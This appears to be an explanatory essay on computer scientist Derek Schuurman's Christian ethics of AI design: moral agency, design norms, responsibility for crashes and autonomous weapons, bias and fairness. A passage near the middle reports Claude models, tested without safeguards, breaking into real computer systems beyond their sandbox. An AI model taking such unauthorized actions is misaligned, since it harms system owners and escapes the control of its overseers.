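# Derek Schuurman on responsible AI design and human accountability

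## Schuurman's work and the ideas he starts from

Derek Schuurman, a computer scientist at Calvin University, argues that an AI system cannot be a moral agent (a being that others can hold responsible for what it does), so people have to answer for its effects. He says those who build such systems should follow "design norms", his standards for good technology, which include justice, caring, stewardship and transparency.

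Schuurman writes as a Christian in the Reformed tradition, the branch of Protestantism that goes back to John Calvin, but he came to the subject as an engineer. He told the Beeson Podcast, a divinity school's interview program, that he worked in industry for about nine years and wondered in his cubicle what his faith had to do with the job. As he recounts in *Derek Schuurman’s biography*, he then earned a doctorate in robotics and computer vision and went into teaching. He published *Shaping a Digital World*, on faith and computing, in 2013, and *A Christian Field Guide to Technology for Engineers and Designers*, with Ethan Brue and Steven VanderLeest, in 2022. According to his faculty page at Calvin University, he now chairs computer science and directs the Calvin Center for Faith and Technology, which the university set up in October 2026. He is also editing *Christian Wisdom for the Age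 of AI*, a book expected in July 2027.

The month the center opened, Calvin hosted "Wisdom in the Age of AI", a conference that Schuurman helped organize. Spiegel (2026), who attended, wrote in a report also titled *Wisdom in the Age of AI* that more than 650 people came. Spiegel counted only five theologians and no biblical scholars among more than 150 speakers. That gap is awkward for a project like Schuurman's, because he says much of his work rests on that of theologians and philosophers.

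### From creation to responsibility

Schuurman starts from an unusually broad idea of creation, which includes stars, fish and trees but also everything else that God intended people to discover. In an interview with the Calvin Institute of Christian Worship (2024), he pictures Adam and Eve standing on sand that contained silicon, unaware that anyone could make a computer chip from it. Chips led to software, and software to AI. In his essay for Christianity Today, *AI Won't Get Us to Heaven* (2025), he adds that machine learning works only because the world has patterns in it, from the petals on a flower to the flow of traffic. On this view, AI is something people discovered in creation, and a Christian has no reason to treat it as evil in itself.

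Schuurman's next idea is sin, which in lay terms is the human tendency to turn good things to bad ends. He borrows two terms from the theologian Al Wolters. "Structure" is what creation makes possible, and "direction" is the good or bad use people make of it. When a chatbot spreads propaganda, the problem is in the direction, not in the underlying mathematics.

Accountability depends on this step, because a fault in the direction belongs to whoever chose that direction. If the fault lay in the structure, an engineer could blame the technology, or blame God for having made it possible. In *Keeping Learning Human* (2026), a piece in Calvin's magazine Spark, Schuurman complains that many researchers concentrate on what AI can do, when people need to work out what they ought to do with it. He describes the choice as a matter of "freedom and responsibility".

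His favorite comparison is with gold, which by his count the Bible mentions 417 times. The Israelites gave gold for the lampstands of their sanctuary, and the Magi brought it to the infant Jesus. People also used the same metal to make a calf, which they worshipped, and greed for gold led them to neglect the poor and go to war.

Gold is a fair comparison for machine learning as a possibility, but a much poorer one for any finished product. Nobody designed gold, and it lies in the ground whether or not anyone wants it, whereas a program that ranks job applicants exists because someone picked the data and decided what counts as a good applicant.

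### Against technicism and dread

Derek Schuurman uses the term "technicism" for faith in technology as the rescuer of the human condition. He takes it from Egbert Schuurman, a Dutch philosopher of technology who is no relation. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Derek Schuurman (2019) calls this faith a form of idolatry because it puts technology in the place where trust in God belongs. One of his examples is Anthony Levandowski, a former Google and Uber engineer who founded a religious group to bring about "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence".

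Few people would join that group. In the Christianity Today essay, Schuurman discusses a more serious opponent, the web pioneer and venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In his 2023 manifesto, "Why AI Will Save the World", Andreessen predicts an infinitely patient tutor for every child, a golden age for the creative arts, and help from AI with everything from curing disease to interstellar travel.

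Andreessen is making forecasts, which don't by themselves amount to faith in AI. Someone could expect everything he predicts and still doubt that it would cure greed. Schuurman's objection applies only to the further step from "AI will do a great deal of good" to "AI will save the world", which is clearer in the manifesto's title than in the predictions he quotes from it. Even if the AI tutors turned out to be as patient as Andreessen hopes, Schuurman would still say that people had put their trust in the wrong place.

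At the other extreme, the writer Paul Kingsnorth wondered in the journal *Touchstone* whether AI is a dark spiritual force, and wrote that "something is crawling towards the throne". Relevant's *The Problem With AI Is Deeper Than You Think* answers both Kingsnorth and Andreessen by quoting Wolters, who says that the Bible does not cast any part of creation as "either the villain or the savior". If God meant people to discover neural networks, the evil in a deepfake comes from the person who used it against someone.

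Schuurman is closer to Kingsnorth than he seems. Kingsnorth blames "our absent-minded passions" for what is coming, and the Relevant essay likewise traces the problem of AI to the human heart. They disagree about whether AI itself is sinister. Schuurman has many worries of his own, including automated cyberweapons and the collapse of trust in institutions. He answered "Yes and yes" when the host of the Beeson Podcast asked whether he was optimistic or nervous about AI.

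Part of Schuurman's answer to dread about AI rests on his faith. He writes in Christianity Today that no "powerful rogue machine" can derail God's plans, which will not help people who don't share that faith. Even believers still have reason to be careful, because the claim is about how history ends and leaves open how much damage such a machine might do first.

### Neither neutral nor unstoppable

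Despite the gold comparison, Schuurman denies that AI is a neutral tool whose effects depend entirely on the user. His 2019 article draws on the media critic Neil Postman, who argued that every tool has a built-in bias toward valuing one thing over another. Schuurman adapts six questions that Postman asked in a talk at Calvin in 1998. They include whose problem AI is solving, which people or institutions it will hurt, and who gains economic and political power through it. In Reformed Forum's *Beyond Babel* (2026), a podcast interview, he denies neutrality for the same reason, saying that people shape their tools and the tools then reshape people's habits and communities.

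The two positions are compatible if direction begins early. In Schuurman's terms, the possibility of machine learning is good, but people use it only through products, and makers give those products a direction before they reach users.

Although Schuurman holds that tools reshape people, he also rejects technological determinism, which he defines as the notion that technology is "an autonomous force beyond our control". He retells a story that the media theorist Marshall McLuhan liked to use, Edgar Allan Poe's tale of a sailor caught in a whirlpool who survives by studying how the currents move. Schuurman concludes that the future of AI is "neither inevitable nor unstoppable".

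This is the weakest part of his case. Poe's sailor escapes the whirlpool but does not stop it. An engineer who refuses to build something may only leave it for a competitor to build, and the story doesn't address this. Schuurman recognizes that individual restraint will not be enough. He warns that AI, left unchecked, will put efficiency ahead of people, and that automation tends to concentrate power. In his essay in Relevant, he calls for regulation as well as better engineers, and praises European Union legislation that bans uses with unacceptable risks and requires assessments of high-risk ones.

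Even audiences sympathetic to Schuurman's ideas may not feel they have a choice about AI. The people at the October conference probably shared many of his premises, but Spiegel came away worried by what he called "widespread resignation" about AI. When one presenter asked a room of about seventy people who kept generative AI out of their writing, seven raised their hands. This is weak evidence of resignation, because it comes from one room and people can use a tool without giving in to it.

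### The design norms

If a product carries its makers' priorities into other people's lives, the makers need some way to examine those priorities while they can still change the design. The norms are meant for this. The current table, Calvin University's *Summary of “Design Norms” for Technology*, has eight:

- Cultural appropriateness: a product should improve the culture it enters without disrespectful or needless disruption.
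- Transparency: users should understand a product well enough to see its dangers and diagnose its failures.
- Social norm: technology should foster good relationships among everyone involved.
- Stewardship: a design should go easy on natural resources, money and people's time.
- Aesthetic norm, or "delightful harmony": a product should work well and be a pleasure to use, with a form that suits its function.
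- Justice: technology should correct injustice and never cause it.
- Caring: a design should help people serve one another and should promote the welfare of all.
- Trust: a device should be safe and reliable, and should not draw people's trust away from God.

The list goes back to Herman Dooyeweerd, a twentieth-century Dutch philosopher who held that reality has fifteen "modal aspects", each with its own laws or norms. Engineering ordinarily deals with the lower ones, such as number, space and physical force. The higher ones are, in order, culture, language, social life, economics, beauty, justice, love and faith. Schuurman's eight norms match these one for one in the same order, with transparency in the place of language and stewardship in the place of economics. Dooyeweerd also thought that people can violate the norms of the higher aspects, such as justice, but not the laws of the lower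 ones, such as gravity. This is why people can be held accountable under the higher norms.

According to Calvin University's *Technology and the Reformed Philosophical Tradition*, a group of scholars whom Calvin brought together in the 1980s applied Dooyeweerd's ideas to engineering in the book *Responsible Technology* (1986), and both of Schuurman's books grew out of it. Chapter 4 of *Shaping a Digital World* applies the norms to computer science. For AI, the table refers readers to his 2026 article in the journal *Christian Higher Education*, "The Challenges and Opportunities of Artificial Intelligence".

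His lists of norms vary a little. Calvin University's *Summary of Design Norms for Technology*, an earlier version of the table, has seven norms and leaves out the social one. His 2026 statement in Spark includes the social norm but omits transparency, though he offers that list only as examples. Some changes look like responses to newer technology. In the current table, the justice entry has a new question about whether a product is unfairly biased, and the social entry includes one about whether it displaces real human relationships.

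In *Justice and Humility in Technology Design*, his co-author VanderLeest describes engineering as a choice between alternative designs, which engineers weigh on technical criteria. The norms add broader criteria. In Mei (2022), *Design norms aim to shape students into thinking Christian engineers*, an article in Calvin's student newspaper, a chemical engineering student recalls writing a report on e-cigarettes. He found them "incredible" as designs, compact and fairly energy efficient, and said they met nearly every norm "except for caring for other people". A technical specification for an e-cigarette would not cover that failure, but the norm gives the designer a reason to reject the product even if it meets every number in the specification.

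Some of the norms translate easily into ordinary requirements. Transparency becomes clear error messages and honest documentation, and stewardship becomes a device that its owner can repair. Others remain questions, and the hard cases come when the answers conflict. Samuel Stonehouse, who graduated in mechanical engineering in 2022, told Mei that the norms could shrink to a "checklist" at the end of a project, and that nobody had taught him what to do when one option is cheaper and another more caring. Mark Michmerhuizen, one of the professors, replied that a full toolbox does not make anyone a carpenter. That is a fair point about training, but it doesn't answer Stonehouse's question. Even a single norm can contain this conflict, since stewardship covers both protecting the environment and keeping costs down.

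According to *Queries for the Design Norms*, a paper on the same framework, earlier writers had shown how a norm affected particular designs but had not fully explored a systematic way to apply one. The paper offers designers a series of questions modeled on the "queries" that Quakers use for self-examination. The questions make it harder to overlook a norm, but they do not rank one norm above another.

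A reader who does not share Schuurman's faith can accept most of the list. Gayle Ermer, who chaired Calvin's engineering department, told Mei that the norms come from a Christian understanding of the world but are not only for Christian engineers. Much of the list overlaps with the American accreditation rules for engineering programs, which already require graduates to consider public safety and welfare along with cultural, social, environmental and economic factors. The exception is the part of the trust norm that concerns God, but an atheist can still use some of it. For example, the table includes a question about what "liturgical practices" go with a device, meaning the habits that train people to love some things more than others, and an atheist can apply that question to a phone.

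A reader who does not share Schuurman's faith cannot adopt his reason for why the norms bind. For Schuurman, they belong to the way God ordered the world, so designers discover them there and answer to God for keeping them. Without that belief, they are values that people have to argue for and agree on. The difference may be smaller in daily engineering than it sounds, because two designers who both believe that God requires caring and stewardship can still disagree about whether to use the cheaper part.

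## Who answers for a driverless car crash or an autonomous weapon

In his 2019 article, Schuurman listed eight ethical questions that AI raises. The first was who is responsible when an autonomous vehicle crashes, and the second was whether lethal autonomous robots have any place in war. He answered neither, and on the crash question he mentioned only the "trolley problem", a thought experiment about whether to let a runaway trolley kill several people or steer it toward one. The trolley problem concerns what the car should do, so solving it would not determine who is responsible for the result.

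Four years later, Schuurman gave most of an answer in *Virtue and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which is about whether an AI system could have virtues such as courage or humility. Only a moral agent can have virtues, so he had to work out what makes someone a moral agent and whether a machine could qualify.

### Why the car does not qualify

Schuurman argues that AI meets neither of the two conditions for responsibility he takes from Aristotle. A responsible agent must have a choice over whether to act (the control condition) and be aware of what it is doing (the epistemic condition).

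Schuurman's argument about control depends on how a neural network works. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until the network does well on a mathematical goal. Once the weights are set, the same input always leads to the same output. Some systems add randomness, but he points out that it comes from pseudorandom algorithms, which are also deterministic. He would therefore say that a driverless car that fails to brake had no choice.

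But people may be in the same position. If physical causes settle everything that happens in a brain, the engineer who built the car had no more choice than the car did, and by Schuurman's argument neither would be responsible. Compatibilists think that people can be free and responsible even if prior causes settle what they do. A driver who brakes for a child, but would have driven on over a paper bag, is responding to reasons, and many compatibilists think that is enough control for responsibility. By that standard the engineer can be responsible, but the car might also count, since it too can brake for children and ignore paper bags. A compatibilist who wants to exclude the car needs some further reason, perhaps that it cannot grasp why killing is wrong.

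Schuurman takes a different approach in the 2019 article. He rejects physicalism, the view that biology, physics and chemistry can fully explain the mind, and denies that humans are "simply complex biochemical machines". People can then have a freedom that a network lacks. This is consistent, but his argument then depends much more on his beliefs about people than on the facts about weights and pseudorandom numbers. His point about determinism wouldn't apply to a car that drew its random numbers from radioactive decay, but that car still wouldn't have chosen anything. Many theologians in his own Reformed tradition have also held that God ordains everything that happens and that people are still responsible, which further complicates his position.

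On the epistemic condition, he writes that an AI system has "no more awareness than a spreadsheet", because it only performs calculations. He took the same position in November 2025, when he told Beeson Divinity School that a language model "has no understanding" and puts together statistically plausible words. But this argument holds only if calculation can never produce awareness, which is the point in dispute.

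The condition also has a less demanding form, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, which concerns what agents know and can consider about the possible results of their actions. A machine might conceivably meet this condition without feeling anything. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a response to work by the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, reports that they went further and argued that computers are, or may soon be, moral agents.

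### The rules for people

If Schuurman is right that a driverless car is not responsible for a crash, it does not follow that some person is, any more than someone must be responsible for a lightning strike. Schuurman writes only that the machine's lack of responsibility does not "preclude the responsibility of those who design and deploy AI systems". To place responsibility on people, he quotes a separate document, under which those who design, develop or deploy a computing artifact are morally responsible for it and for its foreseeable effects.

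The document, known as "the Rules", began at a workshop of philosophers, computer scientists, practitioners and lawyers in March 2010. Miller (2011), in *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts*, credits 50 people with helping to write it. Schuurman quotes one sentence. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2012), in a paper also titled *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts*, give all five rules as they stood in version 27:

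1. The people who design, develop or deploy an artifact are responsible for it and its foreseeable effects. They share this responsibility with those who knowingly use it as part of a "sociotechnical system", meaning the artifact together with the people, laws and customs around it.
2. Responsibility is "not a zero-sum game". One person's responsibility does not shrink because more people become involved, and each person answers for the effects that he or she could reasonably foresee.
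3. People who knowingly use an artifact are responsible for that use.
4. People can make or use an artifact responsibly only if they make a reasonable effort to take the surrounding system into account.
5. People who design, develop, deploy, promote or evaluate an artifact should not deceive users about it or its foreseeable effects.

The second rule matters a great deal for a driverless car, which may be the work of hundreds of people. Grodzinsky and colleagues connect the Rules with what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls the problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a system that it becomes hard to hold anyone to account. Under the second rule, people can't excuse themselves by saying that others were involved too. The rule doesn't settle how much each person should pay, which a court would still have to decide. Grodzinsky and colleagues also note that most software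 developers disclaim all warranties, even for the intended use of their products. A disclaimer may limit a company's legal liability, but under the Rules it does not reduce the moral responsibility.

### One crash, person by person

One of Uber's self-driving vehicles struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Evan Selinger and Brett Frischmann responded by warning about engineers who "hide behind technical efficiency" and claim to make no moral decisions. The essay *Beyond the Trolley Car* quotes this warning with approval.

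A simpler, hypothetical crash of the same kind shows how Schuurman's argument would work. A company is testing a driverless car on public roads at night, with an employee behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. A woman crosses far from any crosswalk. The software does not recognize her in time, the employee is looking elsewhere, and the car kills her.

The designers chose the training data and the tests. People cross outside crosswalks every day, so a car that can't handle this has a foreseeable fault, and designers who never tested for it are accountable. The case is different if they tested thoroughly and the failure came from a highly unusual combination of headlights and rain.

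In a 2022 Beatrice Institute podcast interview (*transcript for Episode 56*), Schuurman distinguished between errors caused by human finiteness and those caused by sin, a useful distinction for such cases. The host had asked whether software bugs are the result of sin. Schuurman replied that even an unfallen Adam could not have written a million lines of code without a bug, because people are finite. But he blamed sin for the harm done by the Therac-25, a radiation machine with a software bug that overdosed several patients, some of whom died. He attributed that harm to "sloppiness", including inadequate testing and neglect of good engineering practice. He said people should accept their finiteness and fight their fallenness. In secular terms, this is close to the difference between an honest mistake and negligence.

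The company that deployed the car decides whether, where and when it drives. If the designers reported a gap in their tests and the managers sent the car out anyway, the managers acted knowingly and had a choice, which meets both of Aristotle's conditions. They also relied on one employee to stay alert for hours while nothing happened. Under the fourth rule, they should have considered how people behave in that job.

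The employee knowingly used the car and her task was to watch the road, so she answers for looking away. She seems less to blame if the company had assured her that the car could handle pedestrians by itself, because she would have had less reason to expect danger. That assurance would also breach the fifth rule.

If the car had been a driverless taxi, its passenger would have chosen little besides the destination. She would have used the car knowingly, but she could not have steered it or judged its software. It is hard to see what she would have to answer for, unless she had ignored a warning.

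### Virtue by proxy and the character of engineers

A car's designers may have moved on to other jobs by the time it crashes. The computer scientist Nick Breems proposed the idea of "subject-by-proxy" for this situation, and Schuurman builds on it. Breems draws on Dooyeweerd, the philosopher behind the design norms, who held that only humans can be subjects in areas such as justice, ethics and faith. On Breems's account, a developer exercises her responsibility by building a system that will still behave according to norms once she is no longer involved. He writes that programs could "inherit" responsibility from the programmer, but the word is unfortunate, because the program receives a way of behaving from its developer, and Breems himself concludes that users and developers must bear the responsibility.

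Schuurman extends this to virtue-by-proxy, his term for machine behavior that mimics a virtue because people designed or trained it to. A humble programmer, who expects to make mistakes, writes software that checks for errors and handles them. A driverless car could imitate a courteous driver. Schuurman insists that the virtue belongs to the people involved, and that a machine that mimics empathy does not feel it.

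He also considers reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and developers use those preferences to tune it. He notices that the virtues then come from the people who give the feedback, not from the programmers. This adds more people to the problem of many hands. Someone who chooses the more civil of two replies controls very little and can foresee even less, so most of the responsibility should fall on whoever wrote the instructions and decided how to use the answers.

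Schuurman calls the practicality of virtue-by-proxy "extremely limited". Tuning a large model takes a vast amount of feedback, and the people giving it disagree and can usually only rank one output above another. Fairness has competing definitions. He finds it hard to imagine how software could even approximate courage or magnanimity, and a computer will miss any part of virtue that cannot be quantified. He adds that justice may sometimes require people to leave something unautomated.

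Schuurman still accepts that virtue-by-proxy presupposes a virtuous designer. AI systems operate "far from the programmer in both time and space", where the programmer can't correct them. He concludes that the education of engineers and computer scientists must form their character as well as their technical skills. Software also affects the character of its users. He thinks an exercise app can encourage self-control, and a streaming service that automatically starts the next episode encourages sloth. If so, a product's foreseeable effects include the habits people pick up from it.

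Character is also the closest Schuurman comes to an answer for the engineering student who asked how to choose between a cheaper design and a more caring one. No list of norms will settle that choice, so the engineer has to use judgment. But the paper offers no evidence that teaching virtue leads to safer products, and his own diagnosis of the Therac-25 supports better procedures just as much. An engineer of middling character will still run the tests if the company won't ship without them. A good engineer is more likely to argue with a manager who has a deadline, but she may lose.

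### When nobody seems to be at fault

Even when everyone involved has been careful, a machine that learns can come to behave in ways that its makers could not predict. It then seems unfair to blame the makers, and it makes no sense to blame the machine. The philosopher Andreas Matthias, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, described this problem in 2004 as a "responsibility gap". Schuurman's argument that a machine can't be a moral agent doesn't close the gap, because it only rules out blaming the machine.

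One reply is that people know in advance that they can't foresee everything. A company that releases a car knowing that its behavior may change unpredictably has risked other people's lives, and it can answer for taking that risk. This argument is convincing when the company was reckless, but less so when it took every reasonable precaution and its cars prevented more deaths than they caused.

Another reply is that people can decide in advance who will answer. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* describes the Rules as one of several attempts to encourage a clear allocation of responsibility. A carmaker could agree to compensate anyone its cars injure, whether or not it was at fault. There might still be no one to blame, but the victim's family would have someone to turn to. This also fits the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh's definition of responsibility, which Schuurman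 quotes, as "answerability and explainability", because a company can owe the family an explanation even if it did nothing wrong.

Much then depends on what counts as foreseeable, which is hard to say about learned behavior. In a recent example, which is not Schuurman's, some Claude models from the AI company Anthropic gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking abilities. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models were deliberately run without cyber safeguards, and a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment let them reach the internet. In an assessment published that September, Anthropic explained that the models' instructions described their surroundings as a simulation without internet access.

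A real break-in is the obvious danger if testers remove a capable model's safeguards, ask it to hack something, and the isolation fails, though nobody could have predicted which systems the models would enter, or how. It is harder to say whether a tester should have foreseen that a model would go through with an attack on a real target. Before the first incident, a tester might reasonably have expected the model to notice that something was wrong and stop. That was no longer a safe assumption afterward, so anyone who runs such a test now has to meet a higher standard under the same rule. Under the second rule, Anthropic answers for its decision about the safeguards no matter who misconfigured the environment. It has also given METR, which evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, which is the sort of answerability that Coeckelbergh's definition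 calls for.

Even if Claude was aware and deserved some blame, people would still be accountable for their own decisions. A truck driver who falls asleep at the wheel is a moral agent, but her employer is still responsible for having put her on a twenty-hour shift. Schuurman could therefore give up his comparison with a spreadsheet and keep nearly everything he believes about human accountability.

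Schuurman would lose some protection against the excuse that a sufficiently independent AI made its own decision. A company might compare itself to parents, who do not answer for everything their grown children do. The comparison is weak as long as the company picks the system's training goals, tests it before release and can switch it off, because parents can do none of these things with an adult child.

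### Autonomous weapons

*Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* (2025), a policy note from HCSS, a research center in The Hague, defines lethal autonomous weapons as those that can find, track and destroy targets, including people, without further human intervention once someone has programmed and activated them.

The same analysis applies to a commander who uses an autonomous weapon as to the car company. A commander who releases such a weapon in a town, knowing that it often mistakes civilians for fighters, is accountable for the civilians it kills. A harder case is a weapon that passed every test and then attacks soldiers who are surrendering. Schieman recounts the philosopher Robert Sparrow's argument that nobody, including the engineer, the commander and the machine, could justly be held accountable for such a crime. The ethics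 of war requires that someone be responsible for an unjustified killing, so Sparrow concludes that no autonomous weapon could meet its standards. Schieman grants that, in an obvious sense, people who let lethal robots loose will bear responsibility for what the robots do.

Sparrow and Schuurman agree that the machine can't take the blame, but Sparrow uses this as part of a case for keeping autonomous weapons out of war altogether. Schuurman's 2023 argument doesn't go that far, because under the Rules the people who deploy a weapon are responsible for its foreseeable effects, and a commander can accept that responsibility and still use it. According to the show's summary, Schuurman's August 2026 interview with Reformed Forum also covered such weapons and why people must keep exercising moral judgment and stay accountable for the results.

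A commander can be accountable for a weapon she activated yesterday even if nobody exercised judgment when it fired. A requirement for human judgment rules out every weapon that fits the HCSS definition if a person must approve each attack, but far fewer if a careful decision to activate the weapon is enough.

Requiring a person to approve each attack would not guarantee accountability either. Schuurman's two conditions apply to the person approving it as well as to the machine. An operator with a few seconds to accept or reject a target may have little real choice and only a faint idea of what she is approving. If the target turns out to be a family, she will be the obvious person to blame, even though she may be among the least responsible.

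Other Christians object to these weapons for reasons that would remain even if a commander accepted full blame for every death. In the World Council of Churches' *WCC general secretary address at the Religions for Peace 2026 International Council* (2026), the general secretary cites a campaign for a pre-emptive global ban on fully autonomous weapons. He argues that leaving decisions about death or injury to machines undermines the "God-given dignity of every human being".

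## Bias, surveillance and energy use

Much of the software that concerns Schuurman helps employers, banks and parole boards choose among people who may never learn that a program scored them. In his 2019 article, Schuurman asked how to handle privacy, transparency and justice when people apply AI to huge collections of data. He left the question open there, as he did with car crashes, but he says much more about it elsewhere.

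### How bias gets into a score

Schuurman discusses bias most fully in *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a Christian Scholar's Review essay on Cathy O'Neil's book of the same name. O'Neil, a mathematics professor who went to work for a hedge fund, calls mathematical models "opinions embedded in mathematics". Schuurman agrees, and traces many of those opinions to the training data.

One of Schuurman's examples is software that predicts where crime will happen. If it learns from arrest records, he writes, it will send police to communities that they already over-police. Suppose two neighborhoods have the same amount of crime, but officers patrol one more heavily and make twice as many arrests there. The program will rate that neighborhood as twice as dangerous. If the department responds with more patrols, officers will make more arrests there, and when the program is retrained, those arrests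 will seem to confirm the mistaken rating.

Hiring software can go wrong in a similar way. A company that trains a program on its current employees teaches it to look for more people like them. If few of them are women, the program may learn to rate women lower. Deleting the column for sex may not help, because a career break or the name of a college can also indicate an applicant's sex.

Bias can arise even when every record is accurate. Schuurman points out that errors are often larger for minorities, because patterns in the majority mainly determine a statistical model. If 95 of every 100 past borrowers belonged to one group, a program designed to minimize total mistakes would reduce them far more by fitting that group well than by fitting the other five borrowers.

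The remedies differ because more records of minority borrowers would help the bank, while more arrest records would only repeat the distortion in the policing data. The justice entry in Calvin University's table of norms includes the question "Is the technology unfairly biased?" That is the right question, but a designer needs to know a lot about lending or policing to answer it.

### Two kinds of fairness in conflict

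Judging whether a system treats people unfairly requires a definition of fairness. Schuurman notes in his 2023 article that fairness to individuals and fairness to groups can conflict. If a bank lowers its standard for one group so that both groups get loans at the same rate, it will treat two applicants from different groups with identical finances differently.

A related conflict can arise between two ways of being fair to groups. For example, a parole board might keep prisoners in prison if a tool flags them as likely to reoffend. In this example, the tool assesses 100 people in each of two groups. In both groups, it flags 60% of the people who would reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags would reoffend.

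| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who would reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 30 | 12 |
| Harmless people flagged | 20 | 8 |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 60% |
| Share of harmless people flagged | 40% (20 of 50) | 10% (8 of 80) |

The company that sells the tool can correctly say that a flag means the same thing whichever group a prisoner belongs to, even though a harmless prisoner in the first group is four times as likely to stay in prison by mistake as one in the second.

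This is a matter of arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a group that would reoffend, *c* the share of reoffenders the tool catches, and *q* the share of its flags that are right. The share of harmless people it flags is then

*c* × (1 − *q*)/*q* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

If *c* and *q* are the same for both groups, only the last term can differ. It is 1 for the first group and ¼ for the second, which explains the factor of four. The company could make the tool wrongly flag the same share of harmless people in both groups by flagging 32 harmless people in the second group instead of 8, but then only 12 of its 44 flags there (27%) would be right. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the tool flags some people wrongly, it can't be equal on all three measures.

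The example shows that someone has to choose which inequality to accept. It is not an argument for leaving the decision to people, because a parole board with no computer would face the same conflict if it made the same pattern of mistakes. The justice norm requires the designer to care about both inequalities but doesn't specify which one to give up. Schuurman suspects that no strictly mathematical description of justice can be complete. He may be right, but the tool still needs a cutoff. Probably the best a designer can do is show the table to the people who run the parole system and make them choose openly.

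### Examining the data, and declining to automate

Schuurman wants human experts to examine the data. His example is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern reverses when someone divides the data into parts. Suppose a bank gets 100 loan applications from each of two groups and approves 65 from the first and 40 from the second. These totals suggest bias against the second group, but the bank approves that group at a higher rate for both small and large loans. It approves 16 of the second group's 20 small applications (80%) and 60 of the first group's 80 (75%). For large loans, it approves 24 of the second group's 80 applications (30%) and 5 of the first group's 20 (25%). The first group has the higher total because it applied mostly for small loans, which are easier to get.

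The breakdown doesn't clear the bank, because its staff may have steered the second group toward large loans. The figures can't show whether that happened, but a person who knows the business can at least ask. The same person should be suspicious of the 50 and 20 in the parole example. Records of reoffending are often records of arrests, so some of the gap between the groups may come from where the police were looking.

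Schuurman also thinks that justice sometimes rules out automating a decision, but he doesn't say which decisions. Human judges are biased too, so he needs a reason why automation would be worse in a particular case. He gives one in his essay on O'Neil, where he says that secret systems leave people with no explanation or recourse. A prisoner can tell a parole board that his file contains an error, or that he has changed, and the board can reconsider. A score that can't take such information into account should not determine the outcome. The board might still consult the score, but if it always follows it, the decision is effectively automated.

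### What transparency can fix

In his 2024 interview with the Calvin Institute of Christian Worship, Schuurman says that a lack of transparency can lead people to ignore justice, because "we don't know about the biases" in software that decides on jobs, loans and parole. Under the transparency norm, it should be clear how a system works, and its documentation should cover its known dangers. Calvin's table also includes a question about exaggerated claims.

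This norm comes closer than the others in these cases to specifying what a designer should do. The designer of a hiring program can write down where the training data came from, which kinds of jobs the developers tested the program on, and how often it was wrong for each group, and anyone can check whether she has done so.

In the table, transparency is owed to "the user", but the user of hiring software is the employer, and the applicant it rejects never sees the manual. However, one of the sample questions is whether "stakeholders" can see the potential dangers, and Schuurman's complaint about recourse makes sense only if those stakeholders include rejected applicants.

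Schuurman's essay blames trade secrets for much of the opacity, and a company could solve that part by publishing its code. Opacity caused by complexity is harder to fix, because even the people who built an AI system may not know why it made a particular decision. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a guide to the EU's law on AI, points out that it is often impossible to find out, which makes it hard to tell whether someone was unfairly turned down for a job.

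People can often detect bias without understanding how a system works inside. The parole table uses only the tool's flags and what the prisoners later did. An auditor can also send a hiring program the same résumé under different names. On the Beeson Podcast in 2025, Schuurman said that there had been "lots of work" showing how bias gets into machine learning. But the rejected applicant has no such findings for the program that rejected her, so publishing its error rates may help her more than publishing its code.

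Transparency does not guarantee justice either. A bank could publish a rule that was unfair to half its customers, although those customers would at least know what to object to.

Documentation makes transparency specific, and justice needs similar detail. The Atlantic Council's *Getting from commitment to content in AI and data ethics* (2021) examines how to turn broad commitments to justice and transparency into specific ones, using informed consent in medicine as its example. Any doctor could claim to respect patients, but it is clear when a doctor has failed in the duty to explain the risks and get the patient's agreement before operating. Schuurman's norms are mostly general values like respect for patients, so an engineering team would have to write the specific duties itself.

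### From faces to recyclable goods

In a 2023 post on ChatGPT for Christian Scholar's Review, Schuurman recalls that many computer vision researchers were working on face recognition when he was a graduate student in the field. He found the problem intriguing but saw "pitfalls for misuse and a myriad of privacy issues", so he chose what he considered a more redemptive use of machine learning, such as sorting recyclable goods by sight. Calvin University's *Derek C. Schuurman* page lists a 2011 paper on this subject that he wrote with Bryan House and David Capson.

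He later saw this choice as an illustration of structure and direction, Wolters's distinction between what creation makes possible and what people do with it. The same methods can learn to recognize a bottle or a face, so he could turn down one use without condemning the technique. He made the choice before connecting it with Wolters's distinction, which suggests that a decent engineer can make such decisions without the vocabulary, and that the vocabulary is more useful for explaining them to other people.

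The norms would not have settled the choice for him anyway. Privacy is not one of the eight norms and does not appear in the table, so a designer has to consider it under justice, caring or trust, and then weigh it against real benefits. Face recognition can help police find a kidnapped child, for example. One question in the table is "Could this design be easily used for unjust purposes?" For face recognition the answer is plainly yes, but the table includes no standard for deciding how much potential for misuse is too much.

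Schuurman's refusal also did nothing to stop other researchers from working on face recognition, which is one reason his call for regulation matters.

### What the EU banned

The EU's AI Act, which Schuurman praised in *Relevant* in 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk. He gave "mass surveillance" as an example of a banned use and "autonomous vehicles" as an example of a high-risk one, though neither quite matches the law. Where the risks are limited, the Act mainly requires transparency. These tiers suit his theology well because they mostly regulate what people do with AI rather than the underlying techniques.

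The European Commission's list of nine banned practices does not include "mass surveillance". The closest bans are on indiscriminately scraping the internet or security-camera footage to build face recognition databases, and on police using real-time remote biometric identification in public places. The second ban would stop police from running live face recognition on everyone who walks through a station, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes three narrow exceptions. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, police may use such systems to prevent a terrorist attack, for instance, or to find a suspect in certain crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

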